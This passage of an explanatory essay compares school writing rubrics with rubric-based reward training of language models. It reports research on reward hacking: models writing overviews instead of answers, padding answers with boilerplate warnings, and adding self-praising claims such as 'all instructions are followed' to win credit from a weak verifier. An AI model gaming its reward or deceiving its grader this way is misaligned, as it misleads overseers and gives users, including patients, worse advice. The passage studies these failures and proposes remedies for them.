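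In the first year, pairs of raters gave the same score 39 to 47 percent of the time on average, compared with 57 to 60 percent on the regular test. Teachers found the first rubric too similar to the regular test's, so the state replaced it with separate scores for organization, content, language and conventions. In the second year, exact agreement on the first three was 28 to 45 percent. Exact agreement was harder to reach on the new scale, which had six levels instead of the regular test's four, but correlations were also lower, at 0.37 to 0.67, compared with 0.75 to 0.80 on the regular test.

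Classroom teachers usually gave the highest scores, but the tasks or the rubric were probably part of the problem. The agency found that even its trained raters agreed with each other only a little more often than the other pairs did.

Teachers thought the pilot had improved their lessons. When the agency asked how it had changed their teaching, 35 percent chose a greater focus on quality through the writing process, and 24 percent chose teaching several genres instead of one. These are teachers' own reports, and many schools joined too late to make the pilot part of the year's lessons. The pilot also gave teachers another rubric to teach from. In the same survey, 57 percent said they used it in normal class instruction, and one teacher wrote, "I used the rubric to guide my instruction."

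The agency concluded that the pilot had not produced a valid replacement for the state test. It called the cost of statewide use prohibitive, even if every teacher donated 25 to 30 hours a year. It recommended giving schools the materials for free, continuing with fewer sites, and looking into computer scoring, which could reduce the cost and make scores more consistent. But computer scoring can be consistently wrong, as when e-rater gave good scores to Perelman's nonsense essays.

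### Prompts that come with evidence

Supplying information with a timed prompt costs much less than running a portfolio system, and all students still write about the same subject. New York supplied texts for all but one of its essays and also told students to use evidence. The remaining essay required them to draw on two literary works they had read.

Hillocks's project at Maine West High School shows what students can do with such a prompt. In one of the letters he reprints, a ninth grader argues for more security at a fictional school. The student points out that vandalism cases rose from 17 to 48 in five years and battery cases from 40 to 107, while enrollment grew by only about 150 students a year. The student saw that a bigger school would have more trouble anyway and tried to rule out growth as the explanation. The letter doesn't take the calculation this far, but growth alone could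 explain the rise in vandalism only if the school had started with about 400 students. The student also admits that cameras and guards would cost money and asks whether safety is worth it.

The letter opens with a demand for action and ends with a paragraph that starts "In conclusion," so it follows some of the usual school form. It also has far better support than the top-scoring letter from Texas. Hillocks considered it typical of the best fifth of the papers.

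The Maine West project also trained biology and social studies teachers to use the same approach to argument. Papers from their classes would have shown whether students used evidence in those subjects too, but Hillocks gives results only for the security prompts.

Requiring students to use evidence does not rule out a formula either. The history teacher in Applebee's study gave students documents on the French Revolution and then asked for three causes. A rubric that rewards evidence could lead a teacher to require two quotations in every paragraph, whether or not the argument needs them. Still, students must at least read the documents to find the quotations.

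### Checklists in England

Many secondary schools in England teach a formula that includes evidence, in which students write about literature in "point, evidence, explain" paragraphs. A student might claim that Macbeth feels guilty, quote his question about whether all the water in the ocean will wash the blood from his hand, and explain that no amount of washing could remove what he has done. The national exams reward quotation and analysis without requiring this pattern. The pattern is better than an unsupported opinion, but like Schaffer's paragraph, it encourages students to deal with one point at a time. A student who thinks Macbeth's guilt and ambition strengthen each other may have trouble fitting that idea into the pattern.

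In primary schools, teachers judge 11-year-olds' writing from pieces written in class, so in some ways the system resembles a portfolio. The national framework introduced in 2016 listed things "the pupil can" do, and a pupil had to show all of them to reach the expected standard. The list included creating atmosphere in a story, using passive verbs appropriately and making some correct use of semicolons, colons, dashes and hyphens.

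Requiring pupils to meet every criterion can narrow teaching more than adding up points does, because strengths can't make up for a weakness. Suppose a pupil has a 90 percent chance of meeting each of eight criteria. If the chances are independent, the pupil will meet all eight only 43 percent of the time. A teacher who notices that a good story lacks a required semicolon therefore has a strong reason to get one into the next piece, even if the time would be better spent on the plot.

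The government loosened the rule for 2017–18, letting teachers overlook a particular weakness if it would otherwise prevent an accurate judgment of the pupil's writing as a whole. In November 2025, the government's Curriculum and Assessment Review recommended changing the framework again to put more emphasis on writing fluently, and changing the separate grammar test to do more to assess how pupils use grammar in their own writing.

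### Judging without a rubric

Kentucky's categories, the Texas rubric and England's statements each gave teachers a list to teach from. Changing the list changed the lessons, sometimes for the better, as with the short stories in Kentucky and the use of evidence at Maine West. Comparative judgement uses no such list. A judge reads two pieces of writing and decides which is better, without scoring either one. Many judges compare many pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale.

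In the simplest version, every piece has a quality value, and the chance that a judge prefers piece A to piece B depends on the difference between their values, *a* and *b*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If the values are equal, each piece has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If piece A is one unit ahead, judges should choose it about 73 percent of the time, and if two units ahead, about 88 percent. The model finds the values that best fit all the choices, so a piece gets more credit for being chosen over a strong piece than over a weak one.

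The student who wrote about a brother's night job could do better under this system than on the invented rubric, where both essays on part-time jobs got 7 points. A judge who finds the brother and the angry customers more interesting can choose that essay without deciding how many points to deduct for a late thesis.

The method can be very reliable if each piece is compared enough times. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 comparative judgement assessments, Verhavert and colleagues estimated that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. These reliability figures describe how well the whole group of judges separates the pieces, so they can't be compared directly with Vermont's correlations between two raters.

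Suppose there are 100 essays and each comparison takes a minute. Each comparison involves two essays, so comparing every essay 12 times takes 600 comparisons, or ten hours. Florida's scorers would need the same time to read each essay twice at three minutes a reading. Thirty comparisons per essay would take 25 hours.

A reliable ranking can still reflect a bias that the judges share, such as a preference for long essays. Ranking also makes it harder to explain a result to a student, who learns that other essays were judged better but not why. A teacher can still give comments, but the judges may have had different reasons.

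The reliability studies don't show whether comparative judgement changes teaching. Teachers would have no official criteria to drill, and they might read a wider range of their students' essays if they took part in the judging. But they would also see which essays ranked highest. If those usually had five paragraphs, some teachers would probably teach that format, as others did after studying the states' scored essays.

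## What happens to a language model trained on rubric scores

A state's rubric usually reaches students through a teacher, who may misread it, ignore it, or teach the five-paragraph essay because it worked for her at school. Training a language model on rubric scores involves no teacher. Software scores the model's answers, then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the answers get worse, large classes or weak teacher training can't be the cause, and researchers can repeat the training with a different scorer to see what changes.

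The comparison with students is loose. A student might write a few dozen scored essays and has other reasons to write well. In one experiment, a model received scores on about a million answers in a day and a half, and it was trained to do almost nothing except raise those scores. A scoring flaw that hardly affects students could therefore have a large effect on a model.

### From criteria to a reward

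Rubric-based training starts with a prompt, such as a medical question, and a list of weighted criteria for answers to it. The model in training, called the policy, writes an answer. A second language model, the verifier, decides yes or no on each criterion. The rubric reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

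Here w₁ is the weight of the first criterion, and c₁ is 1 if the verifier marks the answer as meeting it and 0 if not. The reward runs from 0 to 1. This is analytic scoring with the separate scores added up.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, print a rubric for a question about a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours, and the reference answer is about 150 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose). Suppose one answer reads:

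> I'd give about 150 mEq over the first four hours. This replaces only part of the deficit for now, because correcting all of it at once could overshoot.

Another answer runs to a page. It goes through the man's weight and blood values, explains what they mean, calculates the full deficit as 780 mEq, warns against correcting it too fast, and recommends 300 mEq. The answers are invented, but the criteria, slightly shortened, and the weights come from Gunjal and colleagues:

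| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula for the full deficit | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Says what the patient's deficit means | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
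| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 | 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81 |

The long answer scores much higher than the short one, although it gives twice the recommended dose. No criterion has a higher weight than the correct dose, but the long answer makes up for those lost points with the formula, the calculation and the patient's details. The short answer would score higher only if the correct dose had a weight above 2.7.

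In the usual training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 16, and the method compares them. As Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rubric Dropout*, it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. In a group of four with one answer like the long one and three like the short one, the long answer would get +1.73 and each short answer −0.58. Training would then make the short, correct answer less likely because the long, wrong one scored higher.

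### Why developers use rubric rewards

A program can check whether code runs or a sum is right, but many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no answer that it can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes them as a way to extend reinforcement learning to such tasks. Developers can instead train a scoring model on people's choices between pairs of answers, but Gunjal and colleagues note that such models tend to pick up superficial preferences, for example about length or formatting. With a rubric, developers can also see which criteria an answer met. *DR Tulu* (2025) argues that concrete criteria also make the scores more consistent.

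Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about as many science prompts. Larger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on overall marks from 1 to 10 that a judge gave without a rubric. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31 percent higher than the comparison model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. It scored up to 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

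The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is arguably the better evidence. Its questions have correct answers, so a policy can't raise its score just by writing what a judge model rates highly. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the test.

The best policy was also trained with a verifier that read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, as a holistic scorer does, instead of summing scores. Rubrics written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria. This fits Popham's complaint about vague rubrics, although he also disliked rubrics that apply to only one task.

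Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a model write a checklist of yes-or-no questions from each user instruction. For a request to translate a sentence into Spanish, the questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. A large model rated two answers from 0 to 100 on each question, and small programs checked requirements such as letter counts. The researchers then trained a language model toward the answer with the higher weighted average score.

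This was the only method tested that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, on all five tests. The gains were modest. On one test, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 71.4 to 75.3 percent, and on another, the share of requirements met rose from 78.1 to 84.1 percent.

In early runs, however, the model being trained sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. An overview can mention everything on a checklist. Viswanathan and colleagues took this as a sign of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. They added a criterion to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly, without unnecessary material.

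### One policy and two verifiers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish real improvement from gains in rubric score alone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts.

The rubrics came from a collection that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *RubricHub*. Several language models drafted criteria for each prompt, and a model merged the drafts. That model then added criteria for whatever made two strong answers exceptional, much as Schaffer based her lessons on the features of essays with high grades. The medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria. Li and colleagues reported that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on these rubrics scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 of GPT-5, a much larger model.

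Mahmoud and colleagues ran the training in each subject with two verifiers, keeping the other settings the same. They measured each verifier's accuracy against a panel of three stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent in both subjects but cost much more to run.

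The panel scored the policy's answers at regular intervals, but its scores never affected training. The panel is also an imperfect standard. On a separate set of answers, its models scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with medical and science experts. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

### Answers that fool the verifier

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it, and weighted the credits using the rubric's weights.

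| Share of new credits that were wrong | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, nearly two thirds of the policy's new credits were for things that no panel model could find in its answers. The true share may be higher, because a credit counted as unsupported only if every panel model rejected it.

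The policy did improve at first. The panel's reward for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising almost to the end. HealthBench scores, graded by a different model, rose from 21 to 29 percent by step 200 and then fell to 28. When the strong verifier was used in training, they reached 32 percent and stayed there. The weak verifier's result resembles the score inflation that Koretz found in schools.

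Most of the wrong credits had ordinary causes. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 53,447 of them. In 36 percent, the answer met only some of a criterion's several requirements. In 35 percent, the verifier credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29 percent, the answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea but did not make the required point. Florida's trainers had similarly told scorers that a mention of the camel was enough. The strong verifier made only about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

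Larger models had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training under the weak verifier with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these models higher rewards than it gave the small model, but the share of wrong credits still started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Before any training, the medical model earned a reward of 0.75 from the panel when shown the rubric and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak verifier never raised the reward without the rubric above 0.38. The model could evidently already meet many of the criteria but lacked information about which ones the verifier would check.

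Mahmoud and colleagues used this difference as a warning sign. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to produce those answers without the rubric. While that gap shrinks, the policy is learning to do unprompted what the rubric requires. The measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and both stopped improving midway through training under the weak verifier.

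### Answers that satisfy an incomplete rubric

The strong verifier applied the rubric fairly accurately, but the model trained on its scores still got worse in ways that the rubric hardly covered. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained medical model with the original on 500 prompts, using the three panel models as judges. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they judged without it.

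The two results come largely from the same prompts. On 432 of the prompts, a majority of judges picked a winner both with and without the rubric. On 304 of those, or 70 percent, the trained model won when judges used the rubric and lost when they didn't.

The judges who did not see the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
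|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues instructed these judges that an answer listing many items but getting several wrong "should score lower than a shorter response that is fully accurate". That almost describes the trained model's faults, so the 78.4 percent partly reflects the instructions. Someone who wants a thorough answer and doesn't mind the length might reasonably prefer the trained model, though few would want its additional factual errors.

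A stronger verifier reduced the damage. As scored by GPT-5.4, one of the judges, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The policy that came closest to matching the original model, trained on science with the strong verifier, still won only 37.6 percent of comparisons against it judged without the rubric.

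### What the criteria reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics gave too much credit for adding content. Presence-based criteria credit an answer for including something, such as three symptoms of a disease, while absence-based criteria credit it for avoiding a fault, such as a false statement. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6 percent, with the rest unclassified.

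The policy trained with the strong verifier mostly improved on the presence-based ones:

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
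| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Safety warnings increased the most. They are also among the easiest things to add, because advice to see a doctor suits almost any medical question.

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As a policy met more presence-based criteria on a given prompt, its answers tended to get longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of these criteria met. The longer answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims, but the additional false claims could still mislead a patient.

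Rubric writers can't easily correct this imbalance. They can list the facts a good answer should contain, but they can't list every way an answer can be misleading, rambling or subtly false. Messick would probably call this construct underrepresentation.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance, so their evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. An earlier result also gives some reason to doubt that explanation. About 13 percent of the criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics described pitfalls to avoid, and in a related experiment, leaving such criteria out made no difference to the HealthBench score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that model-written pitfalls may miss the mistakes a policy makes. If so, adding absence-based criteria would help only if they covered those mistakes.

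The same policy's answers to HealthBench questions declined less, by 0.24 points in overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker pattern to HealthBench's better balance, since absence-based criteria carry 22.5 percent of the weight there. But that balance can't explain the smaller drop in quality, because the policy had trained on the other rubrics and these judges never saw HealthBench's criteria. The questions themselves are a more likely explanation.

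### Adding up the points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to summing the criterion scores, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed one that matters, as in the bicarbonate example. Its experiments used two newer small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and repeated the main training runs three times. This is a useful check on Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained only once in each setting and so could not rule out an unlucky run.

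After training, the smaller model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to get medical help not be buried in the text.

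The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. This is stronger evidence about the incentive than Mahmoud and colleagues' correlations, because each edit changed only one thing in the answer. But it shows only what the reward favored, and a policy might not have learned to exploit that.

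Training on the same criteria, but giving credit only when an answer met a whole group of them, recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Halving the length limit made answers 42 percent shorter but recovered almost none of the loss. Adding up scores for individual criteria therefore seems to cause part of the damage, and missing criteria could still cause some of the rest, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest.

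Yang and colleagues also found that the reward and the quality of the answers diverged in Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. For the largest medical model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 steps and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 percent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

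### Where the pattern may not hold

All these policies are small by current standards, and the Qwen2.5 models date from 2024. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their two larger policies only with the weak verifier, so none of these studies tested whether a large model also declines when the verifier is good. A more capable model might find more ways to collect easy points, or it might know enough medicine to earn the difficult ones.

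The evidence of decline also comes from language models. Physicians wrote some of the criteria but did not read the trained models' answers. Model judges can disagree as badly as Diederich's 53 readers did. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two model judges compared trained and untrained models without a rubric. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66 percent of comparisons and the other in 94 percent. In science, one preferred it in 1 percent and the other in 90 percent.

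Rubric rewards don't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run on expert-curated prompts with detailed instructions and four to nine criteria each. The average rubric score on held-out test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the answers became 33 percent shorter. Extra material may have done little to raise the score because there were so few criteria, most of them presumably tied to what the user had asked for. But the run lasted only 50 steps, and the score on the training prompts had started to fall before the end.

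Writing was another exception. Both judges who had disagreed widely about science preferred the rubric-trained model in nearly every writing comparison. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves the reason open but suggests that the writing policies may have worked new material into the text, whereas the medical policies appended it. The tasks also differ, since extra detail often improves a story or an essay, but a parent with a feverish baby mainly needs to know whether to call a doctor.

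## Do rubric-trained models write to a template, and does changing the reward help?

A model can write longer answers without writing to a template. An answer about a baby's fever and one about a heart operation could both run to 10,000 characters and share only their length. Good evidence shows that answers grow to cover the criteria, as in the medical training that Mahmoud and colleagues ran. Whether answers to different prompts come to share one form is a separate question, and it matters more for the comparison with the five-paragraph essay, because critics object that the essay's form stays the same when the subject changes.

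### One form for many prompts

Some training rubrics prescribe form almost as closely as Schaffer's eight-sentence paragraph does. Yang and colleagues print the 16 criteria for a question about the chance that a die shows a number that is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. The answer is 1/2, but a response also earns credit for having at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings. Another question asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A response to that one earns credit for a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and brevity.

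Other criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts. A model that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary can earn those points on any question.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that rubric training can lead to something like template writing. They report that answers late in training consisted largely of "template scaffolding", meaning repeated headers and placeholder lists that met structural criteria but added little content. In science, every late answer ran on until it hit the length limit. However, they did not count how many answers shared a given outline.

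They did measure entropy, which is low when a model assigns nearly all the probability to a single next word. In science it averaged 0.295 under ordinary rubric training, compared with 0.347 and 0.356 under two versions of a remedy described below. All three models had trained on rubrics, so these figures don't show how much rubric training lowered entropy. A model with low entropy could also organize its answers on fever and heart surgery quite differently. Other kinds of training affect entropy too. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, compared two ways of learning from a larger model and found much lower entropy after one of them, before either model had received any rubric reward.

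Stock phrases are another possible sign of a template. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a boilerplate disclaimer can satisfy a criterion that calls for advice to consult a healthcare provider. To test how much credit such general text earns, Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training and had a strong model delete the content a particular criterion required, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0 percent of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 percent. When the strong model instead deleted the general statements and left the required content, the figures were 93.1 and 95.0 percent. GPT-4o-mini's rate was therefore only about 11 points higher for answers with the required content than for answers with only the general statements.

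In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, but it still gets the credit. A sentence like that fits many medical questions, so the reward encourages a model to reuse it. The deletion test can't show how often models do so.

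### Answers that praise themselves

The clearest case of a shared feature is text aimed at the verifier. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. It is much larger than the Qwen models used in most of these studies. In early runs, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", and the verifier gave it a higher reward.

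Wang and colleagues counted such remarks in the output of small models trained on science questions. They prepared the models in two ways before applying the same rubric reward. In the imitation version, the small model learned to reproduce complete answers from a larger model, which was given the rubric and told to maximize the score. In the feedback version, the small model wrote its own answers, and the larger model, also given the rubric, supplied its probability for each possible next word at every point.

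| After 600 steps of rubric training | Imitation first | Feedback first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged for mentioning the rubric or vouching for themselves | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Average score from the training judge | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Average score after regrading flagged answers without credit for such claims | 0.404 | 0.889 |

Two models were asked to derive a formula in statistical physics. The model whose training began with imitation wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, covered the full derivation and met the rubric criteria, and it scored a perfect 1.000. The other model wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

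Three quarters of the answers to different science questions shared the same kind of self-recommendation, which can fairly be called a template. The rubric reward can't be the whole cause, because both models trained on it and only one developed the habit. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the larger model's answers already claimed to meet the criteria, despite instructions not to mention the rubric, and that training then reinforced the claims because the judge scored answers as if the claims were true. When they removed the instruction to maximize the score, the model learned another trick, outlining answers instead of writing them. Viswanathan and colleagues had seen something very similar with their checklists.

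None of these studies measures whether a model's answers to unrelated prompts become more alike after rubric training, with all other training held constant. Researchers could train one copy of a model on summed criteria and another on a judge's overall marks without a rubric, remove the subject matter from the answers, and ask readers which pairs share an outline. They would also need answers from the model before either kind of training, since chat models often use headings and bullet points already. If 30 percent of pairs matched before training, 60 percent after training on criteria and 55 percent after training on overall marks, the rubric would account for little of the increase. The evidence that rubric training makes answers longer is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them more alike.

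### Penalizing known tricks

He and colleagues responded to the self-praise by adding two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires a complete last sentence. They write that this fully solved the problem, but they support the claim with sample answers, not a count. They also trained a verifier on human judgments, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With all the changes together, the model followed every instruction on 58.1 percent of test prompts, up from 51.4 percent.

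Added criteria like these work only against tricks that someone has noticed. Florida's 2012 change had the same limitation, since a scorer who watches for contrived statistics may still give credit for a contrived anecdote.

He and colleagues also tried rewarding an answer only when it met every criterion. This scored 58.1 percent, compared with 53.6 percent when the reward was the fraction of criteria met. The test counted only answers that met every criterion, so it favored the stricter reward. Even so, the fractional reward did better on conversations with several turns, scoring 64.4 percent against 56.4.

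An all-or-nothing reward would be hard to use with the long medical rubrics because, as with England's checklist for 11-year-olds, small risks of missing each criterion add up. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of meeting each of 30 criteria will meet all of them about 4 percent of the time. In a group of 16 answers, there is roughly an even chance that none meets every criterion, in which case all the answers get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

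### Scoring criteria together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tries a compromise called ProRubric. A language model sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups, rewrites each group as a short description, and adds a failure clause naming something that makes an answer fail the whole group. An answer gets the group's points only if it meets everything in the description.

For example, 32 criteria for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident became four groups: recognizing the emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the tests to expect, and communicating clearly. An answer that treats the situation as non-urgent fails the emergency group, no matter how many symptoms it lists.

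These are results for the smaller medical model on the physicians' criteria and on the detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training:

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Detailed criteria | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
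| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a criterion for relevance | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

The simplest change, having the judge read the whole checklist and give one mark from 1 to 10, did as well as ProRubric. This is much like holistic scoring. Gunjal and colleagues had also got their best medical model this way. A judge giving a single mark can give no credit for a fifth safety warning that adds nothing, whereas adding up points for each checklist item would reward it.

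Every trained model in the table still did worse than the untrained one on the physicians' criteria and wrote at least three times as much. Scores are still added across groups, so a model can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. Two judges compared ProRubric's medical answers with the untrained model's without seeing a rubric. One preferred the untrained model in 33 percent of the comparisons it decided, and the other did so in 80 percent.

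The best result in the table came from adding a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it to the ordinary sum raised the score from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as grouping did. The researchers don't count this as part of their method, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. Adding it was in effect teaching to the test, though it describes something a medical model should learn to do.

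Imitation did better than any of these rewards. A model trained to copy answers with high rubric scores reached 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, above the untrained model. So choosing examples with a rubric did no harm here, and the damage came from training the model to maximize the summed score. But the larger imitation model lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, the science test with fixed answers, and in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the self-praise began during imitation.

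The same summed reward raised writing scores by 16.0 points on a separate set of four general criteria, and ProRubric raised them by 24.3. Grouping may therefore help even where summing does no harm. But none of these scores measures whether the stories share the same outline.

### Hiding some of the criteria

Koretz thinks test scores are easiest to inflate when the test covers the same things every year. Yang and colleagues tested a version of this idea with Rubric Dropout, a method that ignores a random 30 or 50 percent of a prompt's criteria at each training step but always keeps at least three. It scores all 16 answers to the prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the comparison is fair. The next time the prompt comes up, the method uses a different set of criteria.

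Suppose two answers are each six points ahead of their group, one because of a single six-point criterion and the other because of six criteria worth a point each. If half the criteria drop out, both leads average three points. But the lead that rests on one criterion is always either six or zero, while the other is between two and four points almost four times out of five. In general, if *f* is the share of criteria hidden and *d*ₖ is what criterion *k* contributes to an answer's lead, then:

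average lead = (1 − *f*) × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)

variance of the lead = *f*(1 − *f*) × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²)

The squares make a lead that depends on one heavy criterion much less steady, and a trick that satisfies only that criterion should take longer to learn. Yang and colleagues present this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

For the largest model, hiding half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The gains were larger on criteria that need some thought. By step 600, the model met 55.9 percent of the science criteria calling for a comparison, up from 41.9 percent when no criteria were hidden. For science criteria calling for an example, the rate rose from 59.5 to 63.4 percent.

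Hiding criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. Three of the criteria for nursemaid's elbow concern the upper age limit, and if each has an even chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only one time in eight. Treating similar criteria as a block hides all three half the time. Grouping criteria this way added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

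Dropout mostly slows the decline rather than preventing it. The best scores during training were about the same with and without dropout, and in science the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, versus 21.5 without it. Hiding 60 percent of the medical criteria did slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left. Almost every figure comes from a single training run, so the one- or two-point differences in medicine could be chance.

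### Repairing rubrics before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for loopholes in a rubric before training starts. One language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another confirms that it is bad. A third revises the rubric so that the answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the revision hasn't spoiled the other criteria. The cycle runs up to seven times. In their simplest example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks until the rubric is revised.

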